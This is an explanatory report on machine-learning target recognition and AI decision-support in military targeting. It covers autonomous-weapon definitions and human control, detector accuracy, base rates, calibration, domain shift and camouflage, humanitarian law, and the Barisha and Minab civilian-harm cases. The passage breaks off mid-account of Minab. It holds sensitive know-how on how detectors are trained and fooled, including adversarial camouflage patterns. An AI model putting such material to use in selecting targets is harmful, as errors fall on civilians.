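# Machine-Learning Target Identification, Military Decision-Support Systems and the Decline of Human Control over Weapons

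## Background on targeting, decision aids and autonomous weapons

Military targeting is the work of deciding what to attack, attacking it and judging the result. Most of that work is handling information. Staffs collect images, radar returns and intercepted messages, argue over what they mean, and draw up lists and plans long before anyone fires. Computers have helped them for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran largely on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from large sets of examples, has since replaced many hand-written rules.

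Armed forces now apply machine learning at three points in targeting. Target recognition software finds objects such as tanks, aircraft or soldiers in sensor data and labels each one. Sensor fusion combines reports from many sensors, which may conflict or count the same vehicle twice, into one picture of what is where. Decision-support software for military staffs uses such a picture to propose targets, weapons and plans, much as a staff officer would.

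A person still approves the use of force in most of these systems, but critics argue that the systems lead to weapons that depend less on human decisions. Judging that claim requires knowing which decisions targeting involves and who makes them.

### The targeting cycle

Every armed force describes targeting in its own manuals. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several published doctrines, including those of NATO and the US Air Force, into a cycle of four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staffs then identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Next, forces find the target and attack it. Finally, someone assesses whether the attack worked.

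A hypothetical strike shows who decides what. An army corps is defending a river, and in the first phase its commander decides to cut off fuel to the enemy's tanks within a week. The commander has set the criterion for choosing targets without naming any, so fuel depots now matter more than radio masts.

In the second phase, analysts search satellite and drone images for places where fuel collects. One of them notices tanker lorries coming and going at a walled yard on the edge of a town and proposes it as a target, a step called target nomination. A targeting officer then ranks the yard fourth among eleven sites. A legal adviser asks whether it also supplies the town's hospital. A weapons specialist picks a missile with a small warhead and proposes firing it at night, when the school next door is empty. Finally, a senior officer signs the list.

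The third phase begins the next night. The list is eighteen hours old, so a drone crew looks at the yard again and decides whether the lorries are still there and whether anyone has walked into the danger area. An officer in the operations room gives permission to fire. In the fourth phase, an analyst compares images from before and after the attack, judges the yard half destroyed and recommends a second attack, which puts the yard back on the list.

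Force is used only in the third phase, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. They add that staffs often run phases at the same time or return to earlier ones. Later checks tend to miss early mistakes. For example, if lorries carrying drinking water are mistaken for fuel lorries, the drone crew will still see lorries, and the officer who gives permission will have a signed list that calls the site a fuel depot.

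### Autonomous weapon systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It attacks whatever matches a target profile, a description people give it in advance in terms its sensors can detect. Such a weapon does not need AI. Some classifications include landmines, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, as an arguable early case. AI may allow weapons to work in cluttered, changing surroundings and pick out individual people, and this prospect drives most of the current debate.

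Governments differ on which weapons count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons can act alone while a person watches and is able to intervene. The wording about groups is open to interpretation. The department's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, and Just Security asks whether a swarm of drones already on its way may hunt for the tanks one by one if the formation scatters, which the US definitions do not make clear.

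There was no international definition of autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, when a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted one by consensus. It covers any combination of weapons and other components that can together identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the group's chair understood these words to refer to what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On this reading, a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class of objects falls under the definition even if people chose the class, but the case is different if the attackers themselves picked out a particular formation. In November, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), states agreed to open a path towards an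 international agreement on such weapons, although the United States and Russia were reluctant to make one legally binding.

The same machine can fall into different categories under the American and international definitions. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. The company has marketed them as having a supervising operator, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. A drone used that way is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. The international definition depends on capability, so the drone would seem to be autonomous under it however the crew behaves, unless the manufacturer has built the drone to require the operator's consent.

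### AI decision-support systems

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to describe, predict or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. It may flag a vehicle in hours of drone video, forecast where enemy troops will move, or recommend a target or a plan. Some products do only one of these things, and others do all of them. A well-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data and highlights potential targets. The director of the agency that ran it called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker" (quoted in Nadibaidze, *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*).

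An autonomous weapon could take over only the third phase of the strike on the yard. Given a profile of tanker lorries and a square on the map, it would replace the drone crew's second look and the officer's permission to fire. Decision-support software could be used at almost any stage. It could point the analyst to the yard, rank the eleven sites, estimate the danger to the school, suggest the missile, track the lorries overnight and measure the damage in the morning. Blanchard and Bruun consider such uses current or near in the second, third and fourth phases. They judged in mid-2025 that help with a commander's overall goals was probably still more an aspiration than a practice.

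The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. Suppose again that the lorries carry water. An autonomous weapon that mistakes them for fuel tankers will attack them unless something prevents it, so Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct. Decision-support software that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so the risk is indirect. Users of the weapon can limit its target types, area and duration before launch, or keep some means of calling it off. Users of the software have to be able to notice and reject a bad recommendation, which is why automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong, matters so much.

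Indirect harm can be large. A weapon with a faulty target profile errs only inside the area its users have set, while a faulty ranking program can repeat the same error in every strike that a staff plans with it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if the software speeds up planning, more attacks may take place before anyone discovers that civilians are present.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software also differ in when a person judges whether an attack is lawful. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon must make that judgement beforehand, and it must remain correct while the weapon searches for a target. A person using decision-support software can judge closer to the time of the attack, but relies partly on information the software has selected.

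The same system can be a decision aid or an autonomous weapon. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration, its rules of engagement and how its users command it can matter more than its inherent properties.

Networks make the boundary between decision aids and autonomous weapons even harder to draw. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari imagines a network in which one sensor captures data, an analytical program processes them and a weapon acts on the output, with the parts changing roles as circumstances require. Earlier drafts of the international definition covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded,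 for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, and thinks that on a literal reading a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply data to one. That reading would cover much decision-support software.

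### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a simpler vocabulary. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until that person approves, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in time. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

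Phrases such as "human in the loop" mean little until the reader knows which step they describe. An officer who gives permission to fire on a yard is in the loop by anyone's definition, but if software found the yard, ranked it and chose the missile, the officer had no part in choosing the target or the weapon. People can also set the rules for an attack and have no part in the firing. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) describes software from a company named Occam that makes Ukraine's existing drones autonomous, so that they wait inside a defined area and strike whatever advances into it. Gui Wainwright, who built the software, describes the human part as front-loaded, meaning that people decide how the system should behave and then let it run. Machine-learning engineers use "human in the loop" differently, to mean the people who label training data and correct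 a model's output, and who may have finished their work years before a weapon fires.

Human control also depends on how much time there is to intervene. The Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles since 1980, can search, track, fire and assess the result without human input. A sailor can switch it off, and so is on the loop. But a missile skimming the waves leaves two or three seconds to react, so the sailor is effectively out of the loop for any single engagement. Saxton argues that anyone who uses these terms should specify who has the authority to decide, whether there is time to intervene, whether an override exists, what the system may attack and how tightly its users have limited it. American policy avoids the terms and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that has its own problems.

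### Two versions of the claim

The claim that decision-support systems lead to weapons that depend less on human decisions has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, people still approve each attack but decide less of it. An officer still signs, but software has drawn up a list of forty targets where there used to be four, and refusing a target takes more effort than accepting it. In the strong form, people no longer approve each attack, because someone has connected the software that recommends targets to the weapon that strikes them, or has changed the setting from manual to automatic.

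Evidence for the weak form has to come from how people behave, including how long they look at a recommendation, what else they can consult, and how often they reject a bad one. Nadibaidze argues that having a human present does not guarantee real judgement, and cites accounts of Israeli personnel who appeared to approve targets within seconds. The strong form concerns engineering and orders. Its defenders have to show that armed forces remove the approval step and that decision aids are part of the reason, because weapons can become autonomous without them, as the Phalanx and the Harpy did long before today's decision aids.

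Writers often blur the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case armed forces may use decision-support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with operators who passively approve whatever the system recommends. Such an operator does decide little, but can still refuse a target after approving forty others, which a weapon in automatic mode does not allow. In US terminology, the passive operator also counts as having selected the target, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous.

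Proof that operators approve recommendations too readily would therefore support the weak form but would not settle whether the strong form is true. An army that learned its officers were accepting every recommendation might give them more time and better information, or it might decide that their approval had become a formality and stop requiring it.

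## Machine recognition of military objects

Approving every recommendation does little harm if the recommendations are almost always right. Their accuracy depends first on recognition, because staff software can nominate a tank or a fuel depot only after a person or a program has found and identified it in an image. Engineers have built programs to do this, called automatic target recognition, for decades. The programs do very well in some tests and badly in others, and much of the difference depends on how closely the test resembles the training data.

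### Detection, classification and identification

Detecting an object means locating something of interest in an image. Classifying it means saying what kind of thing it is, broadly (a vehicle) or narrowly (a T-72 tank). Identifying it, in the strict sense, means picking out the individual item, such as the launcher that fired last night.

Detecting a vehicle, naming its model and recognising the individual vehicle require progressively more detail. A smudge a few pixels wide may be enough to detect a lorry in an open field. Naming the model requires a view of its shape, and recognising the individual vehicle may require a painted number, a dent or an unbroken record of where it has been. Even a correct model name does not establish whose vehicle it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72.

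Soldiers and journalists often say "identify" when they mean "classify", and the meaning of "detect" has shifted too. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that early papers on radar often used "detection" only for the first rough search of an image. Later papers also include the next step, which removes false candidates. Detection rates from 1995 and 2025 may therefore cover different steps.

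### The classical radar pipeline

Much of the published research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground through cloud and darkness. An aircraft or satellite sends out microwaves as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points, where metal corners and edges reflect the signal straight back, with a dark shadow behind them. The bright points change as the radar moves round the tank. Echoes from neighbouring surfaces interfere with one another, which gives the picture a grain known as speckle. People find such images hard to read, which is one reason to automate the work.

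Zhou and colleagues trace the standard design to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. The design has three stages: prescreening, discrimination and classification. Each stage passes on less of the image than it receives.

Prescreening looks for pixels much brighter than their surroundings. A common method, constant false-alarm rate detection, computes the average brightness μ and standard deviation σ of a ring of pixels around each point. It flags the point if its brightness exceeds μ + kσ, where k is a number chosen by the engineers. This threshold rises in bright woodland and falls on a dark runway, so the share of background pixels flagged stays roughly constant. That share has to be tiny because an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels contains 100 million of them, and if one background pixel in a million is flagged, the next stage receives about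 100 false candidates.

During discrimination, the program measures each candidate more carefully and discards those that cannot be targets. A tank seven metres long covers about 23 pixels at a resolution of 30 centimetres, so the program can discard a bright patch 80 pixels long, which is probably a building. Texture and the arrangement of bright points help it exclude tank-sized trees and rocks.

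Classification compares what is left after the earlier stages with a library of known vehicles, using features such as the outline and the positions of the brightest points, and picks the closest match. There is always a closest match, even when the library lacks the vehicle in the image, so engineers have to add a rule for rejecting poor matches. Because the stages run in sequence, a tank under a tree that prescreening misses never reaches the later stages.

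### How a neural detector turns pixels into labelled boxes

A neural network replaces most of these hand-made rules with numerical weights that a training program sets from examples. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for brightness or three for colour. The first layer of a typical detector slides small filters over this grid. Each filter multiplies the pixels under it by its own weights and adds the results, so one filter gives a high value at vertical edges and another at a certain texture. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and their filters respond to larger patterns, such as a row of road wheels or a gun barrel. The result is a coarser grid, called a feature map, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the image.

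The detector computes candidate boxes from this map. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, and a score for every class the detector can recognize. Some designs do this in a single pass, while others first propose regions and then classify them, much as the radar pipeline does. One tank often produces many overlapping boxes, so most designs keep the box with the highest score and delete its near-duplicates. The user sees a rectangle with a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87".

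To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in a set of images and label them. The training program runs the detector on some of the images, computes a penalty for misplaced boxes and wrong labels, changes the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this thousands of times. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector trained this way on 1,700 drone images with about 4,100 labelled soldiers, tanks, rocket launchers and other objects. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor, and the finished detector processed an image in roughly a hundredth of a second.

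The training procedure does not specify which features matter. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every lorry on tarmac, identifying tanks by the grass lowers the penalty as effectively as identifying them by the turret, and the model may learn to rely on the grass.

### What pretrained foundation models add

Labelled military images are scarce, often secret and slow to produce. Foundation models reduce the number needed. A foundation model is a large network trained on a great many images, usually without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of each image. The trained network serves as a general-purpose feature extractor. To build a recogniser for ten kinds of vehicle, engineers can leave the extractor unchanged and train only a small final part, the task head, on their own labelled examples.

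Extractors trained on photographs from the web work poorly on radar without further training. At the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Inkawhich (2025) compared 16 extractors on ten radar tests in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, giving each new image the label of the most similar training image. A version of DINOv2, a widely used model, averaged 29.5% with 86 million parameters. A version of its successor almost eighty times that size averaged only 34.4%. Continuing DINOv2's training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images raised its average to 61.6%. Adding another 68,000, from the same collection as seven of the ten tests, raised it to 79.6%. This is encouraging for armed forces, because their radars constantly produce unlabelled images.

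Labelled photographs of vehicles can still help train a radar recogniser. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) describes a method that uses them to guide the training. The method reached 52.2% on seven civilian vehicle classes, against 41.1% for an extractor trained on photographs and left unchanged.

Some newer models also accept questions in ordinary language, so an analyst could ask how many ships a radar image shows. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 40 of these vision-language models and 75 purely visual ones. The vision-language models built for radar did not clearly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite images. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the shortage of labelled radar data.

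The ratings are a poor guide to accuracy in the field. Chen and colleagues judged each model's performance from its own publication instead of running all 115 on a common test, and the overall rating also rises with citations, openness and popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also warn that the few public radar collections are often used for both training and testing, which can inflate scores.

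### Measures of accuracy

Suppose that a detector has searched a set of images in which people have marked every missile launcher. Its correct alerts are true positives (TP), its alerts on other things are false positives (FP), and the launchers it missed are false negatives (FN). The harmless objects it correctly left alone are true negatives (TN). Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of launchers that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN).
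- Precision is the share of its alerts that are right, TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly marked, FP / (FP + TN).

A detector's results depend on its decision threshold, the lowest confidence score at which it raises an alert. At a threshold of 0.3 it will find more missile launchers than at 0.8, but it will also mistake more civilian vehicles, such as milk lorries, for launchers. The right setting depends on the harm each kind of error would cause. A crew defending a base against missiles may prefer many false alarms to a single miss, while a staff choosing targets in a town should prefer many misses to a single false alarm. An engineer who fixes the threshold at the factory makes part of this choice before any officer sees an alert.

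Researchers often want a score that does not depend on one threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall for each class, and take the area under the curve as that class's average precision. The mean of these scores over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP, usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

A detection also has to be in the right place. The test is intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a lorry's true box is 20 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far forward, the boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, which gives 0.6. The detection counts at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75.

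Many papers average a detector's score over ten requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, for how much its predicted box must overlap the true one. This gives a much lower score than using 0.5 alone. In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a radar detector on 26 kinds of object. It scored 54.5 at a requirement of 0.5, 23.1 at 0.75 and 28.8 on average across all ten. An analyst who only needs to know that a particular ship is in harbour can accept the looser requirement, so the score at 0.75 may understate the detector's usefulness.

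Detectors can also rank differently depending on the measure used. Shuvo and colleagues trained detectors separately on grey versions of their images and on versions that imitated a thermal camera, night-vision goggles and light fog. The detector trained on grey images had the highest recall, 67.1%, but the lowest mAP, 37.4. The one trained on imitation night-vision images had the highest mAP, 48.4. Since the thermal and night-vision images were recoloured versions of ordinary ones, these results provide little evidence of how the detectors would perform with real thermal cameras or in real darkness.

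### Why most alerts can be wrong

Test collections usually contain many targets, but most of what a drone films over a front line and the towns behind it is something else. Suppose a detector that finds 95% of launchers and has a 2% false-alarm rate examines 10,000 objects, 50 of which are launchers. It would mark about 47 launchers (0.95 × 50) and 199 harmless objects (0.02 × 9,950), so only 19% of its alerts would be correct.

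In general, if r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of objects that are targets, then precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 | 200 | 2% |
| 50 | about 47 | 199 | 19% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |

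The detector is the same in every row. With 50 launchers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, nearly forty times lower, for nine out of ten alerts to be right. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. If a stricter setting found 70% of the launchers and marked 0.2% of the harmless objects, it would produce 35 true alerts and about 20 false ones. About 64% of the alerts would be right, but the detector would miss 15 launchers instead of two or three. Checking alerts with a different sensor can also remove false alarms, provided that it does not repeat the first sensor's mistakes.

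This arithmetic matters for both versions of the claim about human control. An officer who reviews the alerts in the middle row has to reject four out of five. If the officer approves them all, or if the system no longer requires approval, 199 harmless objects become targets.

### Why confidence is not the chance of being right

A detector's confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if nine in ten alerts with that score are correct. Engineers call this property calibration, and a detector can be accurate without it.

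A typical image classifier gives each class a raw number z, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. The score of class i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all the classes. With raw numbers of 4 for a tank, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a bus, the tank gets 0.84. If the raw numbers were twice as large, the tank would get 0.98. The tank comes first either way, so doubling the raw numbers for every image would raise the top scores without changing accuracy.

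Training choices raise or lower the scores in the same way. Wu and colleagues used label smoothing, a common technique, to train their network to give the correct class a score of 0.85 instead of 1. A network that did this perfectly would give 0.85 even to vehicles it always recognised. Their network identified vehicles correctly 96.7% of the time in familiar conditions.

Engineers can correct the scores afterwards by comparing them with the detector's record on test images. The correction holds only while conditions stay the same. Suppose that half the objects in the test set were launchers and that a score of 0.9 correctly meant odds of nine to one that the object was a launcher. Among the 10,000 objects above, harmless ones outnumber launchers by 199 to one. Even if every kind of object looks exactly as it did in the test set, the odds that an alert with this score is right are now 9 to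 199, a chance of about 4%.

A network's softmax scores must add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, so a vehicle of any other type may receive a high score for the class it most resembles.

### New places and new angles

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Radar researchers have measured its effects well. The field's standard test, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and contains images of ten military vehicles, mostly taken on the same grassland. Recognition models now score about 99% on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, therefore assembled a harder collection at China's National University of Defense Technology, with 40 civilian vehicle models in five settings. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that this total counts each image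 twice, in two coordinate systems.

The collection includes tests in which the training and test images differ in one respect, such as the setting, the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) or the azimuth (the side from which it images the vehicle). The table gives the percentage of vehicles that recognisers identified correctly.

| What is new in the test images | Best of ten models in Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
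|---|---|---|
| Nothing (50 classes) | 85.2 | 96.7 |
| Setting | 33.6 | 48.3 |
| Depression angle | 43.1 | 71.3 |
| Azimuth | 29.0 | 77.2 |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2 | 98.4 |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6 | 96.6 |

In familiar conditions the problem is close to solved, and *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) reports an even higher 98.4%. The classes in that test include the ten military vehicles from MSTAR. Other researchers imaged those ten with a different radar and at a coarser resolution than the civilian vehicles, so telling the two groups apart may be easier than it seems. These tests also start from small images that each contain one vehicle, so the recogniser does not have to find the vehicle or decide whether one is present.

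Recognizing vehicles in new settings remains difficult. Wu and colleagues' model learned to identify vehicles from examples in open, bare terrain and was then tested on them among factories, city streets and trees. Its accuracy was 48.3%, far above the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 classes, but it was still wrong more often than right. In woodland, its accuracy was 35.0%.

Part of the progress on new settings also comes from pretraining on unlabelled images of those settings. Before training on labels, Wu and colleagues pretrained their model on a large set of unlabelled radar images, including 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR that cover all five settings. In Inkawhich's results, a model pretrained with such images reached 47.6% on new settings, while one pretrained without them reached 27.1% with the same method of adaptation. An army might hold comparable images of a border it has watched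 for years, but would probably lack them for a country it has just entered.

Shaya tested which parts of an image recognisers rely on. With the vehicle blanked out of every training and test image, a modern network could still identify it from the surrounding ground 73.3% of the time on MSTAR, where guessing would give 10%, and 63.3% of the time on 40 classes of ATRNet-STAR. In new settings the ground was misleading, and accuracy rose from 22.8% to 30.8% when Shaya removed everything except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. Pretraining on radar images did not stop this reliance on the ground. SARATR-X, a foundation model built for radar, identified the blanked-out vehicles even more accurately than the first network.

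Shaya also varied the depression angle while keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Uneven coverage lowered accuracy further. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. When most types had them, accuracy fell to 9.0% on the few without them, and the network mostly misclassified those few as better-covered vehicles. The tests covered only civilian vehicles and one kind of network, but armies are likely to face the same imbalance, with many images of common lorries and few of an enemy's newest launcher.

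### Camouflage

Armies also camouflage their vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied how this affects detection at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, with 24 images for each of 15 classes. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, but could find such photographs for only seven of the classes. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), averaged over strict and loose requirements for box position, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles of those seven classes to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

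More photographs of camouflaged vehicles are difficult to collect, so Stein and colleagues used text instructions to have an image-editing model add branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (covers designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor) to their existing photographs. They then retrained the detector on three-quarters original and one-quarter edited images.

| Test photographs | mAP, original images only | mAP, with edited images |
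|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Scores rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. The score for multi-spectral camouflage fell, probably because the editing model had been trained on few examples of it and drew it badly. After Stein and colleagues adjusted the editing model with 14 pairs of images and raised the share of edited images to half, the multi-spectral score reached 79.8, but the overall score for camouflage was then lower, at 64.9.

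Realism accounted for only part of the improvement. Simply laying black bars across the training images raised the overall score for camouflage from 56.8 to 62.6, presumably because the detector could no longer rely on seeing the whole vehicle.

The study shows that developers can fix much of a known weakness with little effort if they can describe or imitate what the detector will be used on. But it does not show how well the detector would find hidden vehicles from the air, because most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups of clearly visible vehicles, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart.

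An enemy can also attack the detector itself. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that patterns designed to fool a detector can sharply reduce its ability to find vehicles.

### Maven's recognition record

Few accuracy figures from military use are public. The best-known ones are about Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a press report that Maven's software recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into its first combat trials.

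Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30%. One would expect a drop of that size from domain shift if the training data contained little snow. In that case, training on suitable images could have reversed much of the drop since then.

The figures are too old to describe the software now in use. They were also published without a false-alarm rate or the proportion of tanks among the test objects, so an officer looking at a Maven alert could not have used them to work out how likely the detected object was to be a tank.

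## Why a recognised object is not yet a lawful target

Even a recogniser that never made a mistake would identify only what kind of object is in the image. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack that object often depends on who is using it, who is nearby and what the attack would achieve.

### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

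Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A farmhouse is normally civilian, but qualifies by its use while a mortar team fires from it. Attackers may target members of the enemy's forces, except those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In case of doubt, attackers must presume under the protocol that a person is a civilian and that a school or a house is not in military use.

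Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. The law sets no ratio for this comparison.

Precautions are the practical steps needed to apply the other two rules. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and times that reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) stress in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that commanders keep these duties whatever technology they use.

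### How much a label settles

The legal value of a label depends on what it names. A correct "T-72" settles most of the question of distinction once the officer knows whose tank it is. A correct "vehicle" settles very little:

| Legal question | What "vehicle" contributes | What else the officer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a military objective? | It is not a tree, a rock or a house | Who is using it, and for what |
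| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Its position, and so its distance from houses | Who is inside or nearby, and what destroying it would achieve |
| Have the attackers taken feasible precautions? | One check by one sensor | What other information exists, how old it is, and whether the attack could wait |

Software can help with some of the missing items, for instance by counting people in drone video or estimating how far a blast would reach. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a fuel lorry the night before an enemy assault might delay the assault, but destroying it after the assault has failed might achieve almost nothing, even though the lorry could look identical in both images. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible.

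### Passengers, surrender and changes of use

Suppose a detector correctly labels an army lorry that is carrying shells, and eight villagers have climbed on for a lift. The lorry is still a military objective, but because the villagers are civilians, the commander has to weigh their lives against the military value of destroying the shells and ask whether the attack can wait until they get off. If a canvas roof hides them, the detector will report one lorry and no people. An officer who concludes from this that nobody is inside has misread the result, because the roof blocked the detector's view.

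A soldier's legal status can change within seconds. A detector might label a man in a trench "soldier" with a score of 0.95, and it would probably give much the same score after he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, since he is still a soldier in uniform. By then it is unlawful to attack him, provided he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. Engineers could train another model to recognise raised hands or a white cloth, but images of real surrenders are scarce, and a badly wounded man may be unable to signal. Someone also has to keep watching after the first decision, because the attack may become unlawful before the weapon arrives.

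Buildings change status more slowly, and often without looking very different from above. A school can become a military objective if soldiers turn it into a barracks, and converting a barracks into a school ends that status. Bruun and Bo, researchers at SIPRI, see a particular risk in using AI to identify objects whose status depends on human activity in and around them. Their example is a system that looks for temporary command centres and mistakes a peaceful religious gathering for one.

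### Barisha, 2019

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the men. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

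The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

On this account, the detector correctly recognised a vehicle, and the mistake was classifying it as a threat. The three men might not have been targeted if a less sensitive detector had missed the vehicle. Better detection can therefore increase civilian deaths if the checks that follow it stay the same.

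Much about the case is still unknown. Maven's part in it became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi does not describe what the alert looked like or what else the commander knew. The commander may have trusted the software too much, or may have been ready to attack any vehicle that close to the raid, even one spotted by a soldier.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The rise counts against claims that the software made strikes safer, but it is weak evidence that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified.

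### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and seven parents. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, of whom 123 were children.

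Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg the most detailed account of how the school became a target. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. American databases had for years listed the compound as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, builders seem to have finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base next door. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

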